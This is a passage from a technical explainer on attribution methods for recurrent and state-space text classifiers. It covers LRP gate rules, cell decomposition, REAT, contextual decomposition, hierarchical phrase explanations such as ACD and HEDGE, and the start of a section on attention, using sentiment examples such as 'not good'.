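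Relevance passes through tanh and the sigmoid unchanged, which solves the saturation problem. The value of the cell with six enthusiastic words is a sum of six equal contributions, so each word gets a sixth of the relevance. Integrated gradients gives the same split, but LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass.

### Who gets the credit for a product?

The epsilon rule doesn't cover products, because a product has no separate contributions to compare. Each of an LSTM unit's three gates multiplies a signal once per word, so an LSTM with 168 units computes about 80,000 of these products for a 160-word review.

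Arras and colleagues tested four rules in their 2019 comparison of explanation methods. Here $z_g$ is the gate, $z_s$ is the signal, and $R_p$ is the relevance of their product. The example has a gate of 0.9, a signal of −0.6 and a relevance of −0.54.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Example: gate, signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0, −0.54 |
| Proportional | $\frac{z_g}{z_g + z_s} R_p$ | $\frac{z_s}{z_g + z_s} R_p$ | −1.62, 1.08 |
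| Absolute-proportional | $\frac{\lvert z_g \rvert}{\lvert z_g \rvert + \lvert z_s \rvert} R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert z_s \rvert}{\lvert z_g \rvert + \lvert z_s \rvert} R_p$ | −0.32, −0.22 |
| Equal shares | $0.5\, R_p$ | $0.5\, R_p$ | −0.27, −0.27 |

The proportional rule comes from work on machine translation. It divides by the sum of gate and signal, although the network never adds the two. In the example, it gives a positive score to a signal that made the product negative. It also becomes unstable when gate and signal nearly cancel, so Arras and colleagues had to raise its stabiliser to 0.2, compared with 0.001 for the other rules.

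Absolute values prevent the sign error, but they favour open gates. Suppose a cell holds 0.1 and a forget gate of 1 keeps all of it. The gate changes nothing, yet the absolute rule gives it 91% of the relevance. Equal shares give it half. The loss recurs at every later word, so even with equal shares, only about 0.1% of the relevance remains after ten words to pass back to the word the content came from. The rest goes to the gates, and from there to biases and later words. This loss probably helps explain why only signal-take-all did well in the arithmetic and deletion tests that Arras and colleagues ran.

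### Gates as weights

Signal-take-all, which the 2017 paper proposed, treats the gate as a fixed weight. The product of gate and signal is then a weighted sum with one term, so the epsilon rule gives all of its relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The gate still affects the scores because it changes the size of the product, which determines the product's share of relevance from the next sum. For example, if a cell adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of old content to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 of new content and has a relevance of 0.53, the old content gets 0.45 and the new content 0.08. With an input gate of 0.9 instead of 0.1, the new content would get a larger share.

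Applied at every step, the rule gives a simple formula for one cell. If each candidate depends only on the current word, the content written at word t gets

$$R_t = \frac{R_T}{c_T}\; i_t\, g_t \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k$$

where $c_T$ is the cell's final value and $R_T$ its relevance. In the earlier example with "The food was not good", the forget gates left 23% of the content stored at "The", so the credit for that content shrinks to 23% as well. But most of that loss happened at "not", and the rule gives "not" no credit for it.

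Arras and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the rule in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*. They approximate the product's relevance as $\mathrm{sigmoid}(a_g) \cdot \tanh(a_s)$ times a constant, where $a_g$ and $a_s$ are the inputs to the two functions, and look for the nearest point where this relevance is zero. Because a sigmoid is never zero, the signal must be zero at that point. The gate is unchanged, so the point differs from the actual state only in the signal. The argument is exact only if the signal is linear or a ReLU. With tanh, the approximation gives a large signal too much relevance. At $a_s = 2$, for example, the estimate is 2, while the true factor is 0.96.

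The argument amounts to choosing a baseline in which the word's content is removed but the gate keeps its value. This baseline suits gates that only regulate flow, but it is a strange choice when another word set the gate, because that word still affects the gate after the content it acted on is gone.

DeepLIFT, a related method, makes the baseline explicit by running the network on both the text and a reference input. It then passes the difference in output backward. Biases cancel because they are the same in both runs. For a curved function, DeepLIFT uses the slope of the straight line between its values in the two runs. In the saturated cell, this slope is about 0.17, while the ordinary gradient is almost zero. According to Arras and colleagues, DeepLIFT was not designed for products. Poerner and colleagues therefore combined its rule for curved functions with signal-take-all, and the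 result performed about as well as LRP.

### "Not good" by hand

The toy classifier's score is v(1 − 2n). If (1 − 2n) counts as the gate, signal-take-all gives "good" the whole score of −1 and "not" 0. An end user would see "good" highlighted as evidence against a positive review and "not" left blank. This is a defensible description of the arithmetic, because "good" supplied the content and "not" only changed its sign. But it is a poor guide to changing the score, since removing "not" would raise it more than removing "good".

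The other rules give different answers. The proportional rule fails because the bracket is −1 and v is 1, so their sum, which the rule divides by, is zero. The absolute rule and equal shares both give each factor −0.5. Splitting the bracket's −0.5 then gives 0.5 to the constant 1 and −1 to "not", so the words' scores add up to −1.5.

Even signal-take-all gives different results depending on which factor counts as the gate. If v were the gate, "good" would get 0, "not" −2 and the constant 1. In an LSTM, the gate is the factor computed by a sigmoid, but the bracket in the toy example isn't a sigmoid and, unlike an LSTM gate, can be negative.

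### Negation in a trained network

Arras and colleagues measured how LRP scores such phrases in a bidirectional LSTM trained to sort film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They used signal-take-all and scored the words towards the class "negative". On average, the negator received 2.5 and the positive word −1.4, so the positive word counted against the negative class, but the negator counted more strongly in its favour. In the toy classifier, scoring towards the negative class gives 1 to "good" and 0 to "not".

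The two results differ because a real network has to reverse the sign somewhere other than in a gate. In the hand-built LSTM unit from the first section, the candidate for "not good" is tanh(1 − 2), or −0.76. LRP passes the −0.76 through tanh to the sum inside, where "good" contributed 1 and "not" contributed −2. "Good" gets 0.76 and "not" gets −1.52. Towards the negative class, the signs flip to −0.76 and 1.52, the same pattern as in the trained network. "Not" gets credit here because it reached the candidate through the hidden state, and the candidate is a signal. (The ratio between the two scores is also similar, but that is a coincidence of the weights chosen for the example.)

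LRP can thus explain the same prediction in two ways, depending on whether training put the reversal in a gate-like factor or in a sum. Methods that only observe inputs and outputs can't distinguish these cases. The distinction is useful to a developer who wants to know how the network works, but awkward for a company that retrains its classifier every month, since the explanations could change while the predictions stay the same.

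The averages also come from favourable cases. Arras and colleagues combined eight negators with the 50 words that the network rated most positive. The network classified 60% of these pairs as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive. They kept the five negators that worked most reliably ("neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor"). "Not" was not among them. They then averaged the 213 pairs, out of 250, that the network classified as negative. The averages therefore show only how LRP scores negations that the network has recognised.

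They built phrases with intensifiers such as "extremely" and "utterly" in the same way. The words in angle brackets stand for the whole group:

| Phrase | Target class | Average scores, in word order | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨not⟩ ⟨good⟩ | negative | 2.5, −1.4 | 213 |
| ⟨very⟩ ⟨good⟩ | very positive | 1.1, 4.5 | 347 |
| ⟨very⟩ ⟨bad⟩ | very negative | 0.8, 4.3 | 173 |
| ⟨not⟩ ⟨very⟩ ⟨good⟩ | negative | 2.74, −0.34, −2.00 | 1,745 |

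An intensifier gets the same sign as the word it strengthens but a much smaller score. In "not very good", both "very" and "good" count against the negative class. These patterns make sense to a reader, but the intensifier often failed to change the network's prediction. It turned only 29% of the positive pairs into "very positive".

The network did worse on phrases like "not bad". Of the negated negative words, 81% stayed negative, 18% became very negative and only 1% became neutral. Arras and colleagues made no average heat map for these phrases because there was no successful negation to explain. A customer who wrote "not bad" and got a negative label would need to know that the network hadn't handled the phrase, and coloured words don't make that obvious.

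### Negation in whole sentences

The same negator can count for or against a class, depending on the sentence. The 2017 paper scored words in film reviews for or against the class "very negative". In "don't waste your money", the "n't" counted against that class because it weakens "waste". Where "n't" or "not" came before "worth", "funny" or "good", it counted in favour. An end user therefore can't read a negator's score as a fixed property of the word.

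LRP also helped to explain some errors. The network wrongly classified "it never fails to engage us" as negative, and the heat map showed that "fails" contributed strongly to this prediction while "never" contributed little. Yet the network did respond to "never" in "never engages us". Arras and colleagues suspect that the strong sentiment of "fails" overwhelmed the effect of "never". In another test, putting "neither" in front of "a must-see film" changed the prediction, but putting "never" in front did not.

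They recommend scoring words towards the class the network predicted rather than the correct class, since the results are easier to interpret. An end user usually wants to know about the predicted class anyway. The network was only 46.3% accurate on the five classes, so some odd heat maps reflect its mistakes rather than LRP's.

### When a gate holds the evidence

Signal-take-all fails when an event matters only because it opens a gate. Arras and colleagues showed this with a small computer game in which a player has to pick up a moneybag before any coins count. They trained an LSTM to predict the final reward from the sequence of events. The network stored the fact that the player had the moneybag and used it to open the input gate for coins. Signal-take-all assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The proportional rule and equal shares both identified the moneybag as relevant,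 though a little relevance remained in the cells.

The moneybag is like "not" in the toy classifier, since it has no value of its own but changes the value of later events. The result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary text classifiers because this LSTM had an unusual design. Its candidate depended only on the current event and its input gate only on the memory, so earlier events could affect later ones only through the gate. In a standard LSTM, the candidate also depends on the hidden state, so "not" can receive credit through the candidate.

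Arras and colleagues chose this design deliberately. They suggest building LSTMs that are easier to explain, for example by fixing the forget gate at 1 so that relevance doesn't fade, and by allowing only positive candidates so that contributions never cancel. They acknowledge that such a network may need more memory cells to solve the same problem. They tested the design on the game but not on text, where separate cells would have to collect positive and negative evidence. "Not" could then affect "good" only through a gate, so signal-take-all would be the wrong rule there.

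### Mamba and other newer designs

Mamba, the state-space model mentioned in the first section, also keeps a running state:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The network computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the input, so they work much like gates. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) started from gradient times input and found three places where the total changes on the way back. One is the state update, where they treat $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants, as signal-take-all does with gates. Another is Mamba's activation function, x · sigmoid(x), where they hold the sigmoid constant.

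The third is a product near the end of each block, where an output gate multiplies the result of the state update. Gradient times input counts this product twice, the same error that gave "not good" a total of −3. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use equal shares here. They also tried holding the gate constant, but that scored 1.577 in a deletion test on film reviews, compared with 1.978 for equal shares (higher is better).

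This doesn't contradict the LSTM results, because Mamba's output gate works differently. Its values can exceed 1 or fall slightly below 0, since it isn't a sigmoid, and it can carry content of its own. It is also applied after the running state rather than inside it, so the halving doesn't repeat with every word. The name "gate" is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing a rule.

MambaLRP did better in the deletion test than six other methods across four text classification datasets and three model sizes. For the smallest model on film reviews, integrated gradients scored 0.857 and gradient times input scored 0.078. The rule for the state update mattered most. Without it, MambaLRP's score dropped from 1.978 to 0.577. MambaLRP took about 0.03 seconds per explanation, compared with nearly a second for integrated gradients.

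MambaLRP also revealed that a model had drawn a correct answer from the wrong part of a text, which checking the answer alone would have missed. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey, 6300, in a long text that also contained the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300". The model produced the correct digits, but the heat map highlighted the room number.

They state that their rules also suit other models with multiplicative gates, such as RWKV and Mamba-2. xLSTM has such gates too, but there seems to be no published test of LRP on it. *LaTIM* (2025) instead breaks Mamba's computation down into the effect of each token on each other token, which helps show what the model retains over a long text.

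Two methods from late 2026 again give the gates a share of the credit, but measure it against a baseline. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how parts of a prompt affect a language model's response. It replaces those parts with a neutral marker, runs the model again and divides the change in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens. The method covers Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer with one gate for keeping old memory and another for writing new content, and passes credit back through both gates to the tokens that set them. On a model that combines such layers with attention, DeltaTrace beat an earlier method, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another.

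Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, extend DeepLIFT to a version of Mamba for images. For a product ab that changes from its reference value $a^0 b^0$, they use

$$R_a = b^0 \Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\, \Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0 \Delta b + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\, \Delta b$$

where Δ is the change from the reference. Each factor gets its own effect plus half of the joint effect. With the empty text as the reference, v rises from 0 to 1 in "not good" and the bracket falls from 1 to −1. "Good" gets 1 − 1 = 0, and "not" gets −1. These are the Shapley values, and exactly the reverse of what signal-take-all gives.

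Crediting the gates improved the explanations only slightly. When Kakati and Puhan ran the deletion test by replacing pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 to MambaLRP's 3.88 on the smaller of two models, and 3.81 to 3.72 on the larger. MambaLIFT's advantage nearly disappeared when they blurred the pixels instead. MambaLIFT also took 3 seconds or more per image, while MambaLRP took less than a tenth of a second.

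Their other experiments show that a correct total is weak evidence that the individual scores are right. When they changed the rule for passing credit back through the running state, the scores still added up exactly, but the correlation between the old and new pixel rankings fell as low as 0.54. Changing the reference from the average colour to black lowered it to 0.11. They also reset the input-dependent parameters of individual blocks to their reference values and measured how much the class score changed. The credit MambaLIFT had assigned to those parameters was almost uncorrelated with the change (−0.12 to −0.01).

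## Splitting the score into words, phrases and their interactions

LRP starts from the class score and works back to the words. Some other methods follow the reading order, tracking what each word adds to the network's memory and how much of that remains after the last word. These methods can score a phrase as easily as a single word. One of them, contextual decomposition, also scores the joint effect of "not" and "good" separately instead of dividing it between the two words.

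### Cell decomposition

The simplest way to measure what a word adds is to compare an LSTM's cell state before and after the network reads it. For word j, with $w_c$ as the output weights of the target class, this gives

$$S_j = w_c \cdot \big(o_T \odot [\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1})]\big)$$

Each word's change starts where the previous one ended, so the scores of all the words add up to the logit. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, tried this score and found that it produced many false positives, because it ignores what the network forgets later. Their improved version, cell decomposition, starts from the final contents of the cell:

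$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot i_j \odot g_j$$

Each term is word j's contribution to the cell, reduced by all the later forget gates. Murdoch and Szlam add the terms in reading order and score each word by how much its term changes the tanh of the running total.

The two versions treat erasing differently. Suppose a cell holds 0.8 when the network reaches "not". A forget gate of 0.3 then cuts this to 0.24, and nothing new enters. Ignoring the tanh, the before-and-after comparison assigns 0.8 to the earlier words and −0.56 to "not", while cell decomposition assigns 0.24 to the earlier words and 0 to "not", as signal-take-all would.

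### Turning an LSTM into a list of phrases

Murdoch and Szlam used these scores to replace an LSTM with a list of phrases. They first collected runs of up to five words in which every word clearly favoured one class. They then ranked each phrase by its average contribution to that class, relative to the other class, across all its occurrences. To classify a new text, a simple program goes down the list until it finds a phrase that the text contains, and returns that phrase's class.

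The top phrases are easy to understand. On Yelp they include "definitely come back again" and "worst customer service ever", and on film reviews "well worth your time" and "never catches fire". But the list is much less accurate than the network:

| Classifier | Yelp | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3% | 87.3% |
| Phrases from cell decomposition | 86.5% | 76.2% |
| Phrases from before-and-after scores | 81.2% | 77.4% |
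| Phrases from gradients | 65.0% | 68.0% |

On Yelp, the best list makes almost three times as many errors as the LSTM. A Naive Bayes classifier, which treats every word separately, had already reached 82.6% on the film reviews, so anyone who wants a readable substitute would do better to train a simple model directly. The phrases are more useful to an auditor who wants an overview of what the LSTM has learned.

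Most of the loss in accuracy comes from ignoring context. The phrase "gets the job done" sounds positive, but one review continues "a sleepy afternoon rental", and the LSTM correctly classified the review as negative. Another review calls a film a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess", which the list counts as negative because of "mess". The gap was smaller when answering questions about films from Wikipedia articles, where short, fixed wordings matter more. Patterns such as "written by" followed by a name were right 74.3% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the LSTM.

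### REAT: new evidence times what remains of it

Du and colleagues extended the idea to GRUs and bidirectional networks with a method called REAT. It assumes that every step keeps a share $\alpha_t$ of the old hidden state and adds some new evidence:

$$h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + \tilde{h}_t$$

The new evidence is therefore $h_t - \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1}$. Every later step keeps only part of it, so the score of word t is

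$$S(x_t) = w_c \cdot \Big[\Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} \alpha_k\Big) \odot \tilde{h}_t\Big]$$

Here is the calculation for one GRU unit reading "food not good", with an output weight of 1:

| Word | Share of old state kept | State afterwards | New evidence | Share left at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | – | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.018 |
| not | 0.6 | −0.20 | −0.26 | 0.3 | −0.078 |
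| good | 0.3 | −0.60 | −0.54 | 1 | −0.540 |

The scores add up to the final state, −0.60. For a phrase that runs from word q to word r, the formula compares the state after the phrase with what is left of the state before it:

$$S(x_{q:r}) = w_c \cdot \Big[\Big(h_r - \prod_{j=q}^{r} \alpha_j \odot h_{q-1}\Big) \odot \prod_{k=r+1}^{T} \alpha_k\Big]$$

In the example, "not good" gets −0.60 − 0.18 × 0.10, or −0.618. This is the sum of its word scores, −0.078 and −0.540. Every phrase score is such a sum, because the states in between cancel out when the word scores are added. REAT's phrase scores are therefore convenient totals that contain no information about interactions beyond what is in the word scores.

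The update rule is exact for a GRU, where $\alpha_t$ is simply the update gate. In an LSTM, it holds for the cell state but not for the hidden state, which passes through a tanh and an output gate. Du and colleagues approximate the cell state by $h_t / o_t$, which ignores the tanh and leads to

$$\alpha_t = \frac{f_t \odot o_t}{o_{t-1}}$$

This "share" can exceed 1. For example, it is 3.6 when the forget gate is 0.9 and the output gate rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The word scores add up to the logit for any values of $\alpha_t$, so a correct total doesn't show that the approximation is good.

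Even for a GRU, REAT is exact only in how it follows the update rule, not in how it divides credit between words. The new evidence at "good" also depends on the earlier words, but REAT credits all of it to "good". In the two-word test case, the classifier carries the running score forward in full, and that score is 0 after "not" and −1 after "good". REAT therefore gives "not" 0 and "good" −1, so an end user would see only "good" marked as negative.

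A network that reads backward would instead add 1 at "good" and then subtract 2 at "not". If a bidirectional classifier averaged the two directions, "not" would get −1 and "good" 0, the same as their Shapley values.

### "Terribly charismatic"

Despite this weakness, REAT helped Du and colleagues find a fault in their LSTM. One film review praises an actor as "talented and terribly charismatic", but the model classified the sentence as negative with 99.97% confidence. REAT showed that "terribly" contributed most to the prediction. Across the dataset, "terrible" and "terribly" consistently counted against a positive label, so the network had apparently learned to treat the two words alike.

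Du and colleagues then tested this explanation by swapping words:

| Text | Original word | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "talented and … charismatic" | terribly: 99.97% negative | extremely: 81.29% positive |
| "talented and … charismatic" | terribly: 99.97% negative | very: 99.53% positive |
| "it's also … effective" | extremely: 99.74% positive | terribly: 99.00% negative |
| "… well acted" | extremely: 99.98% positive | terribly: 87.70% negative |

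The swaps are stronger evidence than the heat map because they show that changing this one word reverses the prediction. End users can also check them for themselves. A filmmaker who disputes the label could point out that the classifier counts "terribly" as negative wherever it appears.

Du and colleagues suspect two causes. "Terribly" is rare in the training reviews, and the network used fixed word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every context. They suggest using vectors that depend on the context instead. Their networks classified every training review correctly but fewer than 82% of the test reviews, so "terribly" is probably not the only faulty cue.

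Another test used 78 film reviews that contained both positive and negative adjectives. REAT scored the positive words higher than the negative ones in 86% to 90% of the reviews, depending on the type of network. Gradient times input did so in 81% to 86%, and integrated gradients in only 42% to 53%, which is close to chance. This test measures plausibility, because people decided which adjectives counted as positive. REAT also did best in a deletion test of faithfulness.

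### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues took a different approach with contextual decomposition. They choose a phrase and split every hidden state and cell state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c$$

The part β comes from the phrase alone. The part γ contains everything else, including the effects the phrase has only in combination with other words. The phrase's score is $w_c \cdot \beta_T$, the part of the logit that comes from the phrase alone.

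The LSTM's equations contain two obstacles to such a split, the curved functions and the products. For the curved functions, the method averages over every order in which the inputs could arrive, much as Shapley values do. With two inputs, the share of the first is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

If "good" adds 1 to the input of a tanh and "not" adds −2, "good" gets a score of 0.48 and "not" gets −1.24, which sum to the output, tanh(−1), or −0.76.

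Averaging matters most when a unit is saturated. Cell decomposition adds the words in reading order, so in the cell with six enthusiastic words, the first word gets 0.76 and the last 0.00008. Contextual decomposition gives each word 0.38, regardless of its position. These six scores add up to 2.28, although the cell's output is 1, and the difference is treated as interaction.

The same procedure divides each gate into a share from the phrase, a share from the other words and a share from the constant b. Multiplying these out gives 15 products in the cell update, as Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, count them. The phrase keeps the five products that involve no other words:

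$$\beta_t^c = (f_\beta + f_b) \odot \beta_{t-1}^c + i_\beta \odot g_\beta + i_\beta \odot g_b + i_b \odot g_\beta$$

The other ten go to γ. That includes the product of the two constants, which would be there without the phrase.

The unit from the earlier section on gates shows how this works. "Good" contributed 0.5 to its input gate and 0.9 to its candidate, and "not" contributed −0.4 and −1.5. Now let the constant add 0.5 to the gate, which is what a sigmoid gives when its input is zero. The gate is then 0.6, the candidate is −0.6 and their product is −0.36. It consists of six parts:

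| | Candidate from "good" (0.9) | Candidate from "not" (−1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate from "good" (0.5) | 0.45 | −0.75 |
| Gate from "not" (−0.4) | −0.36 | 0.60 |
| Gate from the constant (0.5) | 0.45 | −0.75 |

"Good" alone scores 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90, and "not" alone scores 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15. The whole phrase scores −0.36, the sum of all six parts. The interaction is the phrase's score minus the scores of its individual words, which is −1.11.

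In the two-word test case, contextual decomposition scores "good" at 1, "not" at 0 and "not good" at −1, so the interaction is −2. A company could tell a customer that "'good' counted in your favour, but 'not good' counted against you", which is closer to how people talk about the phrase than any split of the −1 between the two words.

### "Used to be my favorite"

Murdoch and colleagues found the negative phrase "used to be my favorite", mentioned in the first section, in a Yelp review. "Favorite" has a coefficient in the top 7% of their logistic regression, but gradients, occlusion, integrated gradients and cell decomposition scored it as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

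The other methods may still be right, because they measure something different. In "not good", removing "good" raises the toy score from −1 to 0, so the word does lower the score in that context. But an end user who sees "favorite" marked as negative will probably conclude that the network gets the word wrong, even though it handles the phrase correctly.

Murdoch and colleagues tested word scores more broadly by comparing them with the coefficients of a logistic regression. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients, 0.51 for occlusion and 0.49 for cell decomposition. On Yelp, cell decomposition had the highest correlation (0.56), followed by contextual decomposition (0.52).

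Arras and colleagues call this kind of test "not adequate" because the regression ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. The objection is strong, since the LSTM classified 4 percentage points more film reviews correctly than the regression did, and scores that matched the regression perfectly could not explain that advantage. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a method handles phrases well, although a very low one would still be a warning sign, because sentiment networks mostly count positive and negative words.

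A second test supports this. Murdoch and colleagues collected long passages whose sentiment was the opposite of the review's, such as praise for an actor in a review that ends in complaint. They measured how well each method's scores separated the positive passages from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradients 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Cell decomposition, the best method in the Yelp comparison, scored 0. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive passages a negative score. Arras and colleagues extend their objection to this test because the sentiment labels came from people who judged each passage out of context.

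Murdoch and colleagues' most original result was a score for the interaction between a negation and the words it negates. They computed it by subtracting the scores of the two parts from the score of the whole phrase. The interaction was clearly positive when the negated words were negative, as in "isn't a bad film", and negative when they were positive, as in "isn't very interesting". With occlusion, the scores for the two groups overlapped around zero. The LSTM had evidently learned to reverse the sentiment of a negated phrase, which a list of word scores can't show.

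### How much of the score belongs to the phrase?

β still depends on the other words, although it is supposed to come from the phrase alone. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) traces this to the averaging step, whose formula contains the rest of the input. If "good" puts 1 into a tanh, its share is 0.76 when the other words add nothing, 0.48 when they add −2, and 0.38 when they add 5. Saphra and Lopez also point out that the two parts can add up almost perfectly even when the credit is divided wrongly between them.

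The treatment of the forget gate causes a larger problem. The phrase's score counts only the parts of the gate's value that come from the phrase and the constant. Suppose the gate is 0.95 at each of the next ten words, with 0.7 from the constant and 0.25 from those words. The network then keeps 60% of what the phrase wrote into the cell, but the score counts only 3%. A remark at the start of a long review could seem unimportant merely because other words helped to preserve it.

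Jumelet and colleagues therefore assign some of the mixed products differently. They studied how a language model chooses verbs in sentences such as "The boys near the car greet". The form of the verb depends on "boys", but the words in between determine when the network should use that information. In their version, the phrase keeps its content even if other words set the gate, as in signal-take-all. For the unit in the table above, this gives "good" 0.54 and "not" −0.90, which now add up to −0.36 and leave no interaction. Whether "not good" has an interaction thus depends partly on the method designer's choice.

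Jumelet and colleagues also object to averaging only over orders that put the constant first. Murdoch and colleagues did this because it improved their results, but it gives the constant too much credit. Jumelet and colleagues noticed the effect only after reviewers had read their paper. Using all orders changed their numbers but not their conclusions.

Jin and colleagues propose to make phrase scores independent of the surrounding words. Their simplest method, Sampling and Occlusion, replaces up to ten neighbouring words with words that a language model suggests. It then measures how much blanking the phrase changes the output, and averages over 20 such replacements:

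$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[s(p \text{ in context } k) - s(\text{context } k \text{ without } p)\big]$$

If "not" preceded "good" in 5% of the sampled contexts, the toy classifier's "good" would get 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A second method, Sampling and Contextual Decomposition, uses the same sampling inside the network. Jin and colleagues compared the scores for an LSTM on film reviews with regression coefficients for words and with people's ratings for phrases:

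| Method | Correlation for words | Correlation for phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Running the network on the phrase alone | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Sampling and Contextual Decomposition | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Sampling and Occlusion | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The third row is the most striking. Giving the LSTM nothing but the phrase takes one short run and no mathematics, yet it did better than contextual decomposition and almost as well as the sampling methods on phrases. In the test case it also gives exactly the same scores as contextual decomposition: 0 for "not", 1 for "good" and −1 for "not good". Anyone who wants to use a more complicated method on an LSTM should check that it improves on this one. (It did much worse than the sampling methods on BERT.)

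Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context-independent scores describe the network's average behaviour, as a global explanation does. A customer can see from them how "my favorite" usually affects the network's output, but not how much it counted in a particular review.

Contextual decomposition is also slow, since it needs a separate pass for every phrase. Scoring all 12,880 phrases in a 160-word review takes about two million word updates, whereas REAT gets all its scores from a single pass of 160 updates. Arras and colleagues found that contextual decomposition failed a subtraction test, in which word order matters. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) applies the method to transformers, using it to find the internal components behind a model's behaviour rather than to score words.

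### Trees of phrases

Du and colleagues use grammar to decide which phrases to show. They divide a sentence into noun and verb groups, such as "The movie", "doesn't serve up" and "lots of laughs", and show separate heat maps for words, phrases and clauses. The groups are easy to read, but they follow English grammar, which may not match how the network combined the words.

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) presents agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which builds the groups from the network's own scores. ACD starts with single words, then adds neighbouring words one at a time to the most promising groups, favouring additions that change the score most. For "not very good", it first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, then adds "not", which makes the phrase negative.

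In one of their examples, an LSTM wrongly classified as positive a review that said a great ensemble cast couldn't lift the film out of the ordinary. The display showed that the network correctly scored the praise for the cast as positive and the rest as negative, and that the error arose only when it combined the two. A developer would therefore look for the fault in how the network combines clauses rather than in its response to any single word.

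Singh and colleagues also asked 11 graduate students, who had all taken a machine learning course, to pick the more accurate of two networks from their explanations. For text, the students did better than chance only with ACD and plain contextual decomposition, and the two did not differ significantly. ACD's tree therefore had no clear benefit in this task, though the students ranked ACD highest for inspiring trust.

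Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, work from the top down. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it where the interaction between the two sides is weakest. Leaving aside the neighbouring phrases, which the method averages over, the interaction between parts a and b is

$$f(a, b) - f(a) - f(b) + f(\text{neither})$$

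For "not good", this is −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2, the same as in contextual decomposition. HEDGE then scores each piece by running the network on that piece alone. It needs no access to the gates, so it works with any classifier. In "a waste of good performance", HEDGE scored "waste of good" as the strongest evidence for a negative label. A bottom-up version joined "waste" and "good" only at the last step.

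To see whether people could use the results, Chen and colleagues hired nine annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each of 100 film reviews, the annotators saw the highest-scoring word or phrase, up to five words long, and either guessed the LSTM's prediction or answered that they couldn't tell. The guesses matched the prediction in 89% of cases with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with occlusion and 68% with ACD.

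This result supports showing phrases, but it provides little evidence about trees because the annotators never saw one. The test also suits HEDGE particularly well, since HEDGE searches for a piece that on its own gives a confident prediction, and the annotators judged each piece on its own. Short phrases with an obvious sentiment will do well in such a test whether or not they drove the prediction for the full review.

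Phrase scores are especially helpful when a network fails to combine words. Chen and colleagues' LSTM labelled one review negative because of the word "bad", failing to account for the phrase "not a bad". HEDGE showed that the LSTM had not combined "not" with "bad", while BERT had.

A full tree is still too much for most end users. Splitting a 160-word review down to single words produces 319 pieces, far fewer than the 12,880 possible runs of neighbouring words but still about twice the number of words. Trees that join only neighbouring words also miss links between words that are further apart. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) lets a tree join words that aren't next to each other. The number of interactions to calculate then grows with the square of the text's length, so building the trees with a sampling method such as LIME takes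 a lot of computation. *PE* (2024) calls the published version of the 2022 algorithm slow, and objects that neither it nor HEDGE takes grammar or meaning into account.

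## Attention weights and extracted rationales

The scoring methods in the previous sections explain a network that has already been trained. The alternative mentioned in the first section is a network that shows its evidence as it predicts, through attention weights or a rationale. Because these highlights come from the computation itself, they may be more faithful than an approximation, but this depends on how the network has processed the words before weighting or selecting them.

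### How attention weights a text

A plain recurrent classifier predicts from its final hidden state, while a classifier with attention uses the states at every position. In a bidirectional LSTM, the state $h_t$ at word t joins a forward state, which covers the text up to that word, with a backward state, which covers the text from that word on. The attention layer scores each state, converts the scores into weights with a softmax and averages the states:

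$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t + b), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The parameters v, W and b are trained jointly with the rest of the network. The output layer computes the logit of each class c as $z_c = w_c \cdot h_\alpha$.

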